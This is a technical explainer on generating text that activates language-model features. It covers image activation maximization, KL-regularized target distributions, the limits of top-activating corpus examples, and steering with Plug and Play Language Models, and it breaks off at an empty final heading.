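# Generating text that activates a language-model feature, with language models as the prior

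## Features, activations and the idea of a generative prior

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. One routine task is to find out what makes a feature, a single internal unit of a language model, respond. Researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and read the passages on which the feature responds most strongly. They can also have a language model write new text, either by pushing its choice of words toward whatever raises the feature's response or by asking it for passages that should or should not raise the response. The idea comes from work on image recognition, where researchers have synthesized pictures to activate single neurons since 2009. They found that a generative model can keep a synthetic input realistic, but that using one makes it hard to tell what in the result comes from the feature and what comes from the generative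 model.

### Tokens, neurons and dictionary features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. After each token it outputs a probability for every entry of the vocabulary as the next one. The product of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur is the probability of the whole text x:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

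This number is tiny for any text of ordinary length, so researchers mostly quote the cross-entropy, the average of −log p per token, which is lower for more predictable text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1 for 12-token slices of the Pile, a large public text collection. It treats prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably within the range of normal text.

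To make a prediction, the model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. A neuron is one position in such a list. Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, has high activations on "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Thompson and colleagues found that activations above 5 almost always occurred on phrases like these, but many unrelated prompts also produced activations of up to 5. Such mixed responses are common, which makes it hard to give each neuron a single explanation.

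Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply different units. An SAE is a separate, much smaller network that takes the activation vector h at one token, with n entries, and re-expresses it as a list of m entries, where m is larger than n and most of the entries are zero. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, the encoder and the decoder are

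f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to bring the reconstruction ĥ close to h, while a penalty on f(h) keeps few entries active. Each entry of f(h) is the activation of one dictionary feature, a term that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses for the learned vectors. The matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

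The activation of a single dictionary feature with ReLU is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus an offset, with negative results set to zero. If the offset is −2, a weighted sum of 3.1 gives an activation of 1.1, and a weighted sum of 1.5 gives an activation of 0.

The formula does not guarantee that an entry means anything to a person. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. An explanation of a feature is a claim that its values correspond to a particular named concept in this way, and test text is used to check such claims.

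The word "feature" covers both neurons and dictionary features, because generating text for either requires only a number that can be read at every token. For a whole passage x, the activation a(x) is usually the maximum over its tokens. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), a method that searches for strongly activating prompts, uses the value at the last token instead.

### Activation maximization in images

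Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and applied to it a technique that Erhan and colleagues had introduced in 2009. Training a network means changing its weights while the images stay as they are. Activation maximization does the reverse. The weights stay fixed, and the procedure starts from a blank image, computes the score of the chosen class, and works out by backpropagation how a slight change to each pixel would alter that score. It then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for the image I that maximizes

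S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the class score and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. A hidden neuron can take the place of the class score without any other change.

Optimizing an image for activation alone tends to produce a picture that resembles nothing. *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) describes images full of noise and high-frequency patterns, which it attributes partly to layers that downsample the image and so create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. More generally, natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and optimizing for activation alone does not keep the image within that fraction. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents images that no person could recognize but that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence, including white-noise static classified as a lion.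 Such images reveal something about the network, but they are little help in understanding how the neuron responds to the inputs the network normally receives.

The early remedies relied on rules of thumb about what photographs look like, such as penalizing large differences between neighbouring pixels, or applying a slight blur or random shift at each step. These helped only partly, and *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still described current methods as often producing unrecognizable pictures with repetitive patterns.

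### A learned prior

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the rules of thumb with a second network. Their generator G turns a code y, a vector of numbers, into an image. Two of the paper's authors, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, had trained it in earlier work to reconstruct photographs from the internal activations of an image classifier, under pressure from a further network that tried to tell its output from real photographs. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels. It looks for the y that maximizes

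a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ at 0.005. The gradient runs from the target neuron back through the classifier, through the image and through the generator to the code, and only the code changes. Whatever the search finds is thus an image that the generator can draw. Nguyen and colleagues also clipped each entry of the code to the range that real images produce, which improved the pictures substantially. The results looked far more like photographs than earlier ones, though the quality fell when the target network's architecture differed from that of the classifier behind the generator, and faces came out badly.

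With a prior this strong, a picture might show what the generator tends to produce rather than what the neuron responds to. In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested this directly by training three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half containing normal photographs and half containing altered ones. They cut the altered images into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They then used the unchanged generator to make pictures that activated the output neurons. Neurons trained on normal photographs gave coherent pictures in natural colours, while those trained on altered ones gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. So the prior did not hide gross properties of what a neuron had learned. This is good evidence about layout, colour and sharpness, but weaker evidence about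 finer details, such as whether the grass under a lawn mower comes from the neuron or the generator.

*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from unconstrained optimization, which yields adversarial noise, to choosing real examples from a dataset. Real examples are realistic, but they cannot separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. A learned prior is close to the dataset end of the scale and shares some of that weakness. Image research has since moved on to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt so that the picture a frozen diffusion model generates from it activates the chosen neurons.

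Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, gave the approach a probabilistic form. Let p(x) be the probability of an image under some model of natural images, and p(active | x) the probability that the condition of interest holds for it. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | active) ∝ p(x) · p(active | x)

The first factor, the prior, favours realistic inputs, and the second favours inputs that meet the condition. Either can be replaced without changing the other, hence the name "plug and play". Nguyen and colleagues draw images from this distribution by taking many small steps from a starting point. Each step is the weighted sum of a move toward higher log p(x), a move toward higher log p(active | x), and a little random noise. The older methods correspond to particular choices of the three weights. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give unconstrained activation maximization, which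 produces fooling images. A large weight on the first part pulls every sample toward a generic picture.

The noise is also meant to make the samples more varied. The 2016 generator method, which added no noise, tended to produce the same composition from different starting points, and its pictures closely resembled the few training images with the highest activation. Sampling with a learned prior on the code gave far more variety. For a hidden neuron that earlier work had labelled a face detector, the samples included human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble a face, such as the windows of a house. Someone who saw only the best picture would have drawn too narrow a conclusion about that neuron.

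### Why text is different

These methods depend on changing the input by small amounts, which isn't possible with text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced by a different token, and the gradient at one token only roughly predicts the effect of that replacement. One can optimize the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model and then round each to the nearest real token, but the rounded text may activate the feature only weakly, as Thompson and colleagues point out in their account of earlier attempts. Text is easier in another respect, because language models already provide the prior that image researchers had to build, and they compute p(x) exactly, token by token. The image generator draws pictures without assigning them a probability, and the plug-and-play samplers had to approximate the gradient of log p(x) with an additional network.

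### The target distribution

With an explicit prior one can write down what a generator of activating text should aim at:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · a(x)) / Z

The number β ≥ 0 sets how much the activation counts. Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerator over all texts, makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 the distribution is the language model's own. As β grows, probability moves to texts with higher activation. The exponential reweights the prior, as p(active | x) does in the image formula, but it is not a probability because it can exceed one.

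There is a reason for choosing the exponential over some other increasing function. Suppose one wants a distribution r over texts with high average activation that stays close to the language model. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(r‖p), the average under r of log(r(x)/p(x)), which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximize is then

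E_r[a(x)] − (1/β) · KL(r‖p)

where E_r is the average under r. The definition of q gives p(x) = Z · q(x) · exp(−β · a(x)). Put this into the divergence and it becomes

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β · E_r[a(x)] − log Z

The average activation cancels when this goes back into the objective, and what remains is

(1/β) · (log Z − KL(r‖q))

Z does not depend on r, so the best choice is r = q, the only distribution for which KL(r‖q) is zero. No other distribution with the same divergence from the language model as q has a higher average activation.

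Fine-tuning chat models on human preferences uses the same mathematics, with a reward in place of the activation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a prior language model updated on evidence from the reward. In that literature, β usually stands for the weight on the divergence, as in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). The exponent is then the reward divided by β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the prior.

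Three texts with invented numbers illustrate the trade-off for the "for example" neuron. Text A is an ordinary remark without any such phrase, and text B is an ordinary sentence that contains it. Text C strings such phrases together, as in "ie for example", and is the kind of text that Thompson and colleagues found to activate the real neuron strongly.

| Text | Prior probability | Activation | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 1 |
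|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0 | 77.6% | 4.8% |
| B | 0.0199 | 5 | 19.2% | 14.6% |
| C | 0.0001 | 12 | 3.2% | 80.5% |

At β = 0.5, the weight of B is 0.0199 · exp(2.5), or about 0.242, compared with 0.98 for A and 0.040 for C. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.263, gives the shares. The average activation rises from 0.10 under the prior to 1.3, at a divergence of 0.44. At β = 1, the average activation is 10.4 and the divergence is 7.4. Most samples are then C, which the language model would write once in ten thousand attempts.

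Text B, a normal sentence in which the feature fires, is probably the one a researcher would most like to see, but it is never the most probable of the three. A is the most probable until β reaches about 0.77, and C is from there on, while B's probability peaks at roughly a third. Sampling therefore finds B fairly often, but a method that returns only the highest-scoring text would miss it at every setting. Thompson and colleagues, for example, maximize the activation minus λ times the cross-entropy, which is equivalent to looking for the most probable text under q with β equal to the number of tokens divided by λ. Their prompts had 12 tokens and λ ran from 0.1 to 10, so β ran from 120 down to 1.2. They used a range because the best weight varies widely between features. Activations have no common unit, and a β that is mild for one feature can produce gibberish for another.

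### Guided decoding and blind prompting

Sampling exactly from q is infeasible for real text. Z is a sum over every possible passage, and the correct probability of the next token depends on all the continuations that could follow it. That probability is proportional to the model's own probability for the token multiplied by the average of exp(β · a(x)) over those continuations. One could instead draw texts from the language model, measure their activations and reweight them, but text C would turn up only about once in 10,000 draws. Searching a corpus has the same problem, with the size of the corpus as the number of draws.

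Guided decoding approximates q by measuring the activation as the text is written and changing the choice of tokens accordingly. Plug and Play Language Models do this by shifting the model's hidden states, while other methods score candidate continuations or revise a finished draft. All of them need access to the subject model, which contains the feature, throughout the writing, but they can find text that nobody had thought to try. This is how Thompson and colleagues found that the "for example" neuron also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple".

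In prompting, a generator receives an explanation of the feature, or some passages that activated it, and writes new passages that should or should not activate it. The researcher runs these through the subject model only after they are complete. Because the generator isn't optimizing for activation, its sentences tend to be natural, but they also stay within what the prompt suggests. Asked for sentences that introduce an example, a generator will write "for instance" and "such as", and hardly ever the misspelling "exmaple". If the feature doesn't activate on "for instance", the explanation was too broad. A guided search might never have revealed this, since it moves toward text that activates the feature and discards the rest.

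## Top-activating corpus examples and what they leave out

Searching a corpus for passages that activate a feature takes little compute per feature and yields natural text. But the search returns only passages that activate the feature, so it misses those where an explanation predicts activation but the feature stays at zero.

### The corpus procedure

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe a typical version in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which studies SAEs with up to 34 million features trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They ran text from the Pile and from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, through the model and recorded how strongly each feature fired at each token. For most features, they show examples from the 20 passages with the highest activations. They also divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into equal intervals and drew random passages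 from each.

The extra samples are needed because the strongest activations can make a feature look more interpretable than it is. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that early work on SAEs found very interpretable activations, especially near the top of the range. Some researchers sample by rank instead of by strength. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), for example, used 40 passages per feature, four from each tenth of its activations ranked by strength. If the range of strengths is instead split into equal intervals, a few very strong activations can fill several of them, whereas sampling by tenths reflects how often each strength occurs.

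SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*). People can't read passages for so many features, so researchers usually have a language model read them and write an explanation of each feature. Websites such as Neuronpedia then show each explanation next to the feature's passages.

A single pass through the corpus collects activations for every feature in the dictionary. The subject model processes each token once, and the SAE's encoder then computes every feature's activation at that token. Most of these are zero, so researchers need to store only the nonzero ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens of web text and SAEs with fewer than 60 active features per token. If 50 features are active at each token, the pass yields 500 million nonzero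 activations, an average of about 3,800 per feature in a dictionary of 131,072. Guided decoding, by contrast, needs a new search for every feature.

Individual features vary widely around that average. In the 131,072-feature SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of the features in a layer activated no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never activated. These shares depended heavily on the text. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, 15% activated no more than 200 times and 1% never activated. With the original web text in passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, only 5% never activated. A feature without examples may therefore respond to text the researchers didn't include.

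A corpus sample can also miss a rare feature entirely. If a feature fires on a fraction r of all tokens, a sample of N tokens contains N · r activations on average, and the chance that it contains none is about exp(−N · r). A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens therefore has a 37% chance of not appearing in a 10-million-token sample, and finding 40 examples would take about 400 million tokens. Real features tend to fire several times in the same document, which makes it even more likely that a sample contains no activations.

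Larger dictionaries make this problem worse because they contain features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that definition, about 2% of the features in their smallest SAE were dead, and 65% in the largest. A sample of that size can't distinguish a feature that never fires from one that fires once in 100 million tokens.

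### The interpretability illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is an early warning about the top examples for neurons. BERT, a Google model from 2018, turns a sentence into 768 numbers in its final layer, and the study treated each number as a neuron. The study ran the same search for top examples on four text collections: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from a random subset of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

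Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection where Bolukbasi and colleagues describe it. Among the Quora questions, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and were about events such as an air battle in 1940 or a football club's plans for a stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who searched only the Quora questions could reasonably have called it a neuron for song titles.

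To see how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so the top examples did have more in common. Yet the patterns changed with the collection, with an average of 2.5 different ones per neuron. For random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the 768 numbers, both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets, about the same rate as for neurons. A shared theme among the top sentences is thus weak evidence that a neuron represents that theme.

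Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the collections, each of which covers only a small part of English. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy from BERT's representation of the sentence alone. BERT also places sentences on similar subjects close together. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a subject, even if the direction is unrelated to that subject elsewhere. Some annotators also reported far more patterns than others, which suggests that they saw a few that weren't there.

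A few unusual sentences also came up repeatedly as top examples. Among the Quora questions, the 1% farthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion remained when the researchers removed these outliers.

These results describe neurons in one layer of an older kind of model, so as a description of models they are now mainly of historical interest. Paulo and colleagues later found more encouraging results for dictionary features. They explained features of Gemma 2 9B with passages from two corpora and tested the explanations by detection, in which a language model reads an explanation and decides which passages activate the feature. The median accuracy was 74% with one corpus and 76% with the other, against 51% for explanations assigned at random. Features can therefore be explained about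 equally well from either corpus, but the two corpora may still lead to different explanations of the same feature, which was the problem in BERT. The older paper's advice to test a claim on several collections still holds for this reason.

### Precision and sensitivity

Searching more collections doesn't remove the other limitation, that every example is a passage on which the feature fired. Suppose an explanation links a feature to some concept. Precision is the share of the passages activating the feature that contain the concept. Sensitivity is the share of the passages containing the concept that activate the feature:

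precision = passages with the concept that activate the feature / all passages that activate the feature

sensitivity = passages with the concept that activate the feature / all passages with the concept

Take a corpus of 1,000,000 passages, of which 1,000 contain the concept. The feature fires on 200 passages, and 190 of those contain it.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
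| Concept present | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 10 | 998,990 | 999,000 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 200 passages that activate the feature, 190 contain the concept, so the precision is 95%. The concept appears in 1,000 passages, so the sensitivity is 190/1,000, or 19%. If the ten exceptions are among the weaker activations, the top 20 passages all contain the concept and the explanation looks perfect. Sampling from lower activation levels would eventually find the exceptions, but not the other 810 passages that contain the concept, because their activation is zero.

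Reading random passages that don't activate the feature hardly helps, because only about one in 1,234 of them contains the concept. A sample of 1,000 would include fewer than one such passage on average. A keyword search can find these passages if the concept has a fixed wording, as a name does. Finding a concept such as sarcasm would first require a reliable way to recognize it in a large corpus.

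Writing new passages avoids that search. If a generator wrote 50 sentences that contained the concept and resembled the concept sentences in the corpus, the feature would fire on an average of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 of them. The count would usually fall between 4 and 15 by chance. Even at 15, the researcher would know that the feature misses much of what the explanation covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* and found many interpretable features with poor sensitivity.

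The estimate depends on how closely the new sentences resemble the old ones. Suppose the feature responds to one common wording of the concept and the generator uses that wording most of the time. Then 40 of the 50 sentences might activate the feature, even though its sensitivity in the corpus is 19%.

Low sensitivity can mean that the explanation is too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature, found in earlier work by Bills and colleagues, that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Their automated scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". That explanation covers the passages on which the feature fires, but also many on which it does not. The paper treats the explanation as a predictor of the feature, so it describes this as good recall and poor precision. In the terms defined above, the explanation's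 recall is the feature's precision, and the explanation's precision is the feature's sensitivity.

The feature itself may also have gaps. In what SAE researchers call feature absorption, a feature may fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature does. Kim and colleagues describe a related case in which two features divide the vocabulary of mathematics between them with no discernible rule. Each seems to have a single clear meaning on its own, so corpus examples can expose the gap only to someone who looks at both features. Kim and colleagues' system therefore lets users compare the examples of similar features side by side.

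### The checks in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Templeton and colleagues tested both rates, one much more thoroughly than the other. They chose four features with straightforward explanations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. To measure precision, which they call specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well the text at each of about 1,000 activations per feature matched the explanation.

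Strong activations all received high ratings, and ratings fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. The paper offers several possible reasons, including that a feature might respond weakly to related ideas, that the SAE might separate features imperfectly, and that the explanation might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up more at low strength.

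Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about this, since the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. That is a reasonable defence of the top examples as evidence of precision, but it doesn't address sensitivity. A missing activation may matter a great deal to someone using the feature to detect a concept. The paper acknowledges that the four features were not a representative sample. In a separate comparison using the same ratings, randomly chosen dictionary features were significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer.

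"Scaling Monosemanticity" has no comparable measurement of sensitivity. It says that producing text about a concept in an unbiased way is difficult, and that a feature may represent something narrower than its examples suggest. As a basic check, it used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. On every sentence, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. This is strong evidence that the feature doesn't depend on the English name. But a few sentences defining the bridge can't show how often the feature fires when a text mentions the bridge in passing, and the other three features had no such test.

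The same paper shows how hand-written text can correct a first impression by separating explanations that fit the first example equally well. One feature fired on a Python function with the misspelled variable name "rihgt", which suggested a feature for typos, or perhaps for typos in Python. The researchers tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and the feature fired again. It did not fire on misspelled English prose, but it did fire on code that divided by zero or passed invalid input to a function. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but noted that they had not shown it to cover all of them.

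### Explanations written from the strongest examples

Choosing passages from the top of the activation range can also change the explanation. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features, using Llama 3.1 70B to write each explanation from 40 passages. They scored the explanations on 100 activating passages, ten from each activation decile, and 100 passages that did not activate the feature. They used both detection and fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage fit the explanation.

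| Passages shown to the explainer | Median detection accuracy | Median fuzzing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 72% | 73% |
| Random activating passages | 74% | 76% |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 74% | 77% |

The overall differences are small, but there is a consistent trade-off. Explanations written from the strongest passages were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature and worse at recognizing those that do, particularly weak ones. A test that used only the strongest passages would not have shown this, because a narrow explanation fits them well.

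For one feature, the top examples led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things, from physical barriers to chemistry and data processing. Random activating passages showed that the feature also responds to "buff" and to "Buffy", the television series, and the broader explanation raised detection accuracy from 74% to 93%. For another feature, the top examples worked better. They were clearly about food, and the resulting explanation reached 89%, while random activating passages led to a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and possession that scored 54%, barely better than chance. Mixing strong and weak examples is thus safer on average, but it can obscure a pattern that is obvious in the top examples.

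### What corpus examples do well

Corpus passages are natural text that nobody has optimized to activate the feature, so a researcher doesn't have to wonder whether an odd phrase came from the search or the generator. But the examples found depend on the corpus chosen. Templeton and colleagues warn that their corpus contained no conversations in the format that Claude's developers use for fine-tuning, so it might not clearly show features that respond mainly to such text.

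A random corpus sample also shows how often a feature fires and how its activations are distributed, which generated text can't show. The feature in the worked example fires on one passage in 5,000. A generator asked for the concept might produce 50 relevant sentences in a row, and the share that activate the feature wouldn't measure how rare the concept is in ordinary text. Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If a feature fires on every mention of a rare concept and on 0.1% of all other text, most of its activations may still be false positives.

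A corpus search can also reveal a meaning that nobody had proposed, because the search doesn't require an explanation to start from. A researcher who believed the buffer feature was about protective barriers would have had no reason to ask a generator for sentences about Buffy.

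## Steering hidden states with Plug and Play Language Models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) extends the plug-and-play method from images to text. Its method, PPLM, pairs GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 345 million parameters, with a much smaller attribute model that scores how well a text fits a topic or sentiment. During generation, PPLM adjusts the vectors that GPT-2 computes from tokens, since the tokens themselves can't change gradually. It does this without changing GPT-2's weights.

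If the score were a feature's activation, the same procedure could generate passages that activate a feature too rare to find by searching a corpus. But the procedure changes the model's internal state, and the feature is part of that state, so its activation can rise even if the text stays the same.

### One decoding step

For each token in the text so far, every layer of GPT-2 stores two vectors, a key and a value. To predict the next token, each layer compares the current token with the stored keys to compute a weight for each earlier token, then adds up the stored values using those weights. Earlier tokens influence the prediction only through these stored keys and values, together called H. PPLM adds a small change, ΔH, to H.

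A step begins with an ordinary forward pass, which gives the unmodified distribution p over the next token. The attribute model then computes a score. For a topic, it is just a list of words, and the score is the log of their combined probability:

log p(topic | x) = log Σ p(w), summed over the words w on the list

If the words on a science list have a combined probability of 2%, the score is −3.9. At 10%, it would be −2.3. Backpropagation gives the gradient g of this score with respect to ΔH, which starts at zero and moves in the direction that raises the score:

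ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here α is the step size, and γ sets how strongly the gradient's length affects the step. With γ = 1, every update has length α. Dathathri and colleagues repeated the update three to ten times per token. To control the topic, they used three updates with α = 0.01 and changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens.

Without further constraints, the text would soon degenerate into the equivalent of fooling images. PPLM therefore includes a penalty in the quantity it maximizes:

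log p(topic | H + ΔH) − λ · KL(p̃ ‖ p)

The distribution p̃ is the model's prediction with the altered store, and λ is 0.01. After the last update, PPLM also mixes the two distributions and samples the next token with probability proportional to

p̃(w)^μ · p(w)^(1−μ)

where μ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the altered model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the original model gives it 0.0001. With μ at 0.9, the token's weight before normalization is about 0.05. Even if the original probability were one in a hundred million, the weight would still be 0.02, so mixing at this setting only mildly restrains unlikely tokens. The model draws from the ten most probable tokens, and the procedure starts again for the next one.

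### Topic control in GPT-2

Dathathri and colleagues tested seven topics, including science, religion and the military, with 20 opening phrases such as "The issue focused on". Each variant of the method produced 420 passages, and three people judged each comparison. Some variants generated ten candidates and kept those with the best attribute scores.

| Variant | On topic | Perplexity | Fluency (1 to 5) |
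|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 39.9 | 3.60 |
| Unaltered GPT-2, best candidates | 15.8% | 38.4 | 3.68 |
| Altered states, one sample | 46.9% | 43.6 | 3.39 |
| Altered states, best candidates | 51.7% | 44.0 | 3.52 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, here under a separate language model. Altering the states made the passages far more likely to be on topic but slightly less fluent. Selecting among candidates helped much less, since few of GPT-2's ordinary continuations were about the topic. A baseline that only raised the probability of the listed words reached 35.7%, while PPLM reached 47.8% in the same comparison. PPLM also brought in related words that were not on the list. For instance, a science passage contained "question" and "philosophers" before its first listed word.

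For sentiment, where the attribute model was a trained classifier, selection alone raised the success rate from 19.3% to 41.5%, slightly more than altering the states alone (39.6%). Doing both raised it to 73.7%. The difference from the topic results probably reflects how often the unaltered model writes suitable text. By the same reasoning, a researcher needs gradients only for a feature that rarely fires on ordinary text.

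Too large a step size can make the text repetitive. With the opening "The potato" and the science list, the usual step size of 0.01 produced a passage about potatoes and health. At 0.05, the passage soon began repeating the word "experiment" over and over. Dathathri and colleagues found that stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens made such repetition much less common.

### A feature in place of the classifier

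PPLM accepts any differentiable attribute model, and *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) points out that adding a new one requires no retraining. A feature's activation a(x) is also differentiable, so log p(topic | x) can be replaced with β · a(x), which is the log of the exponential factor in the target distribution q, up to a constant. This version is constructed from the published formulas and does not describe an experiment.

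The generator must now be the subject model, or at least contain it, because the gradient has to run from the feature back to the stored keys and values. This requirement also determines the prior, so if the feature belongs to a small model that writes poorly, the test passages will be poor too. λ also needs a new setting for each feature because activations have no common unit. Their scale would not matter without the penalty and with γ = 1, since the formula divides by the length of the gradient.

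Which token the score is read from matters most. Suppose the feature responds to the state after layer 12 of a 24-layer model. If the score is the activation at the latest token, it depends only on the keys and values in the first 12 layers, so its gradient with respect to those in the last 12 is zero. More importantly, the model has already chosen that token. The updates can raise the activation at that token by changing what the first 12 layers take from the earlier text, but the next word changes only if the higher activation happens to affect the prediction.

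The score can instead come from the next token, which is closer to how Dathathri and colleagues handled their sentiment classifier. Because the next token hasn't been chosen yet, they took the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, which are the vectors that enter the first layer, and averaged them, weighted by p̃. They then passed this average through the model as if it were a token. The gradient reaches all 24 layers, because all of them help to determine p̃. If this second pass uses the original store, the activation can rise only through a change in the probabilities of the next token, which is what a researcher wants. The drawback is that the feature may respond differently to the average than to a real token. If "example" has a probability of 60% and "instance" 40%, the average is a vector between their embeddings that no real token has.

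If the score is the maximum activation over the whole passage, the gradient can become zero once the feature has fired. Suppose an earlier token reached an activation of 6 and the upcoming one would reach 3. A small increase to 3.1 leaves the maximum at 6, so the gradient is zero and the model writes the rest of the passage normally. But a score that always rewards the upcoming token keeps steering the model toward activating words, and may lead to a string of them, like the repeated "experiment". Dathathri and colleagues had the same problem with word lists, because they wanted a listed word to appear at least once, not at every step. They adjusted the normalization to make updates smaller when a listed word was unlikely to come next.

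A further difficulty is that an inactive dictionary feature has a gradient of exactly zero, so the updates have no direction to follow and the formula divides zero by zero. The gradient is zero because a small change to the state leaves the feature inactive. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and JumpReLU, a common alternative, also sets positive values to zero if they fall below a learned threshold. Dictionary features are inactive on most tokens, so the gradient would usually be zero at the start of a passage.

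One remedy is to use the value before the nonlinear function as the score. With an offset of −2, a weighted sum of 1.5 gives −0.5, and one of 1.9 gives −0.1. Both activations are zero, but the second state is closer to activating the feature, and the gradient points in that direction. The researcher would still report the actual activation at the end. Differences below zero may not mean anything for text, because only active features contribute to the reconstruction that the SAE is trained to produce. Starting from an opening phrase that already activates the feature avoids the problem, but it also keeps the search close to examples the researcher already has.

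### Running the text through the unaltered model

In the image method, the generator can influence the target neuron only by changing the picture. In PPLM, the altered keys and values also feed directly into the layers that compute the feature, so an activation of 8 during writing may come from the words, the alteration, or both. The alteration also persists, because the model uses the altered keys and values to compute those of each new token.

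The remedy is to discard all stored keys and values, run the finished text through the unaltered subject model and record the feature's activation. Only this activation measures how the feature responds to the text. If the opening phrase activates the feature on its own, the researcher should also subtract the activation measured on unsteered continuations of the same phrase. Dathathri and colleagues did not need this re-run for their main results, because their judges saw only the finished passages.

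This check is needed even when the output is fluent. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared the hidden states that real text produces with random states that had the same mean and covariance. They measured how much each state's length grew or shrank from one layer to the next. At the layers where this measure best separated the two, it ranked a natural state above a random one in 96.5% to 99.7% of pairs, depending on the model. The random states became more like natural ones as they passed through later layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. They didn't study PPLM's updates, but their results suggest that a model can write coherent text from a state that no text would have produced. A feature's activation in such a state may not occur in any passage.

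### Adding the feature's direction

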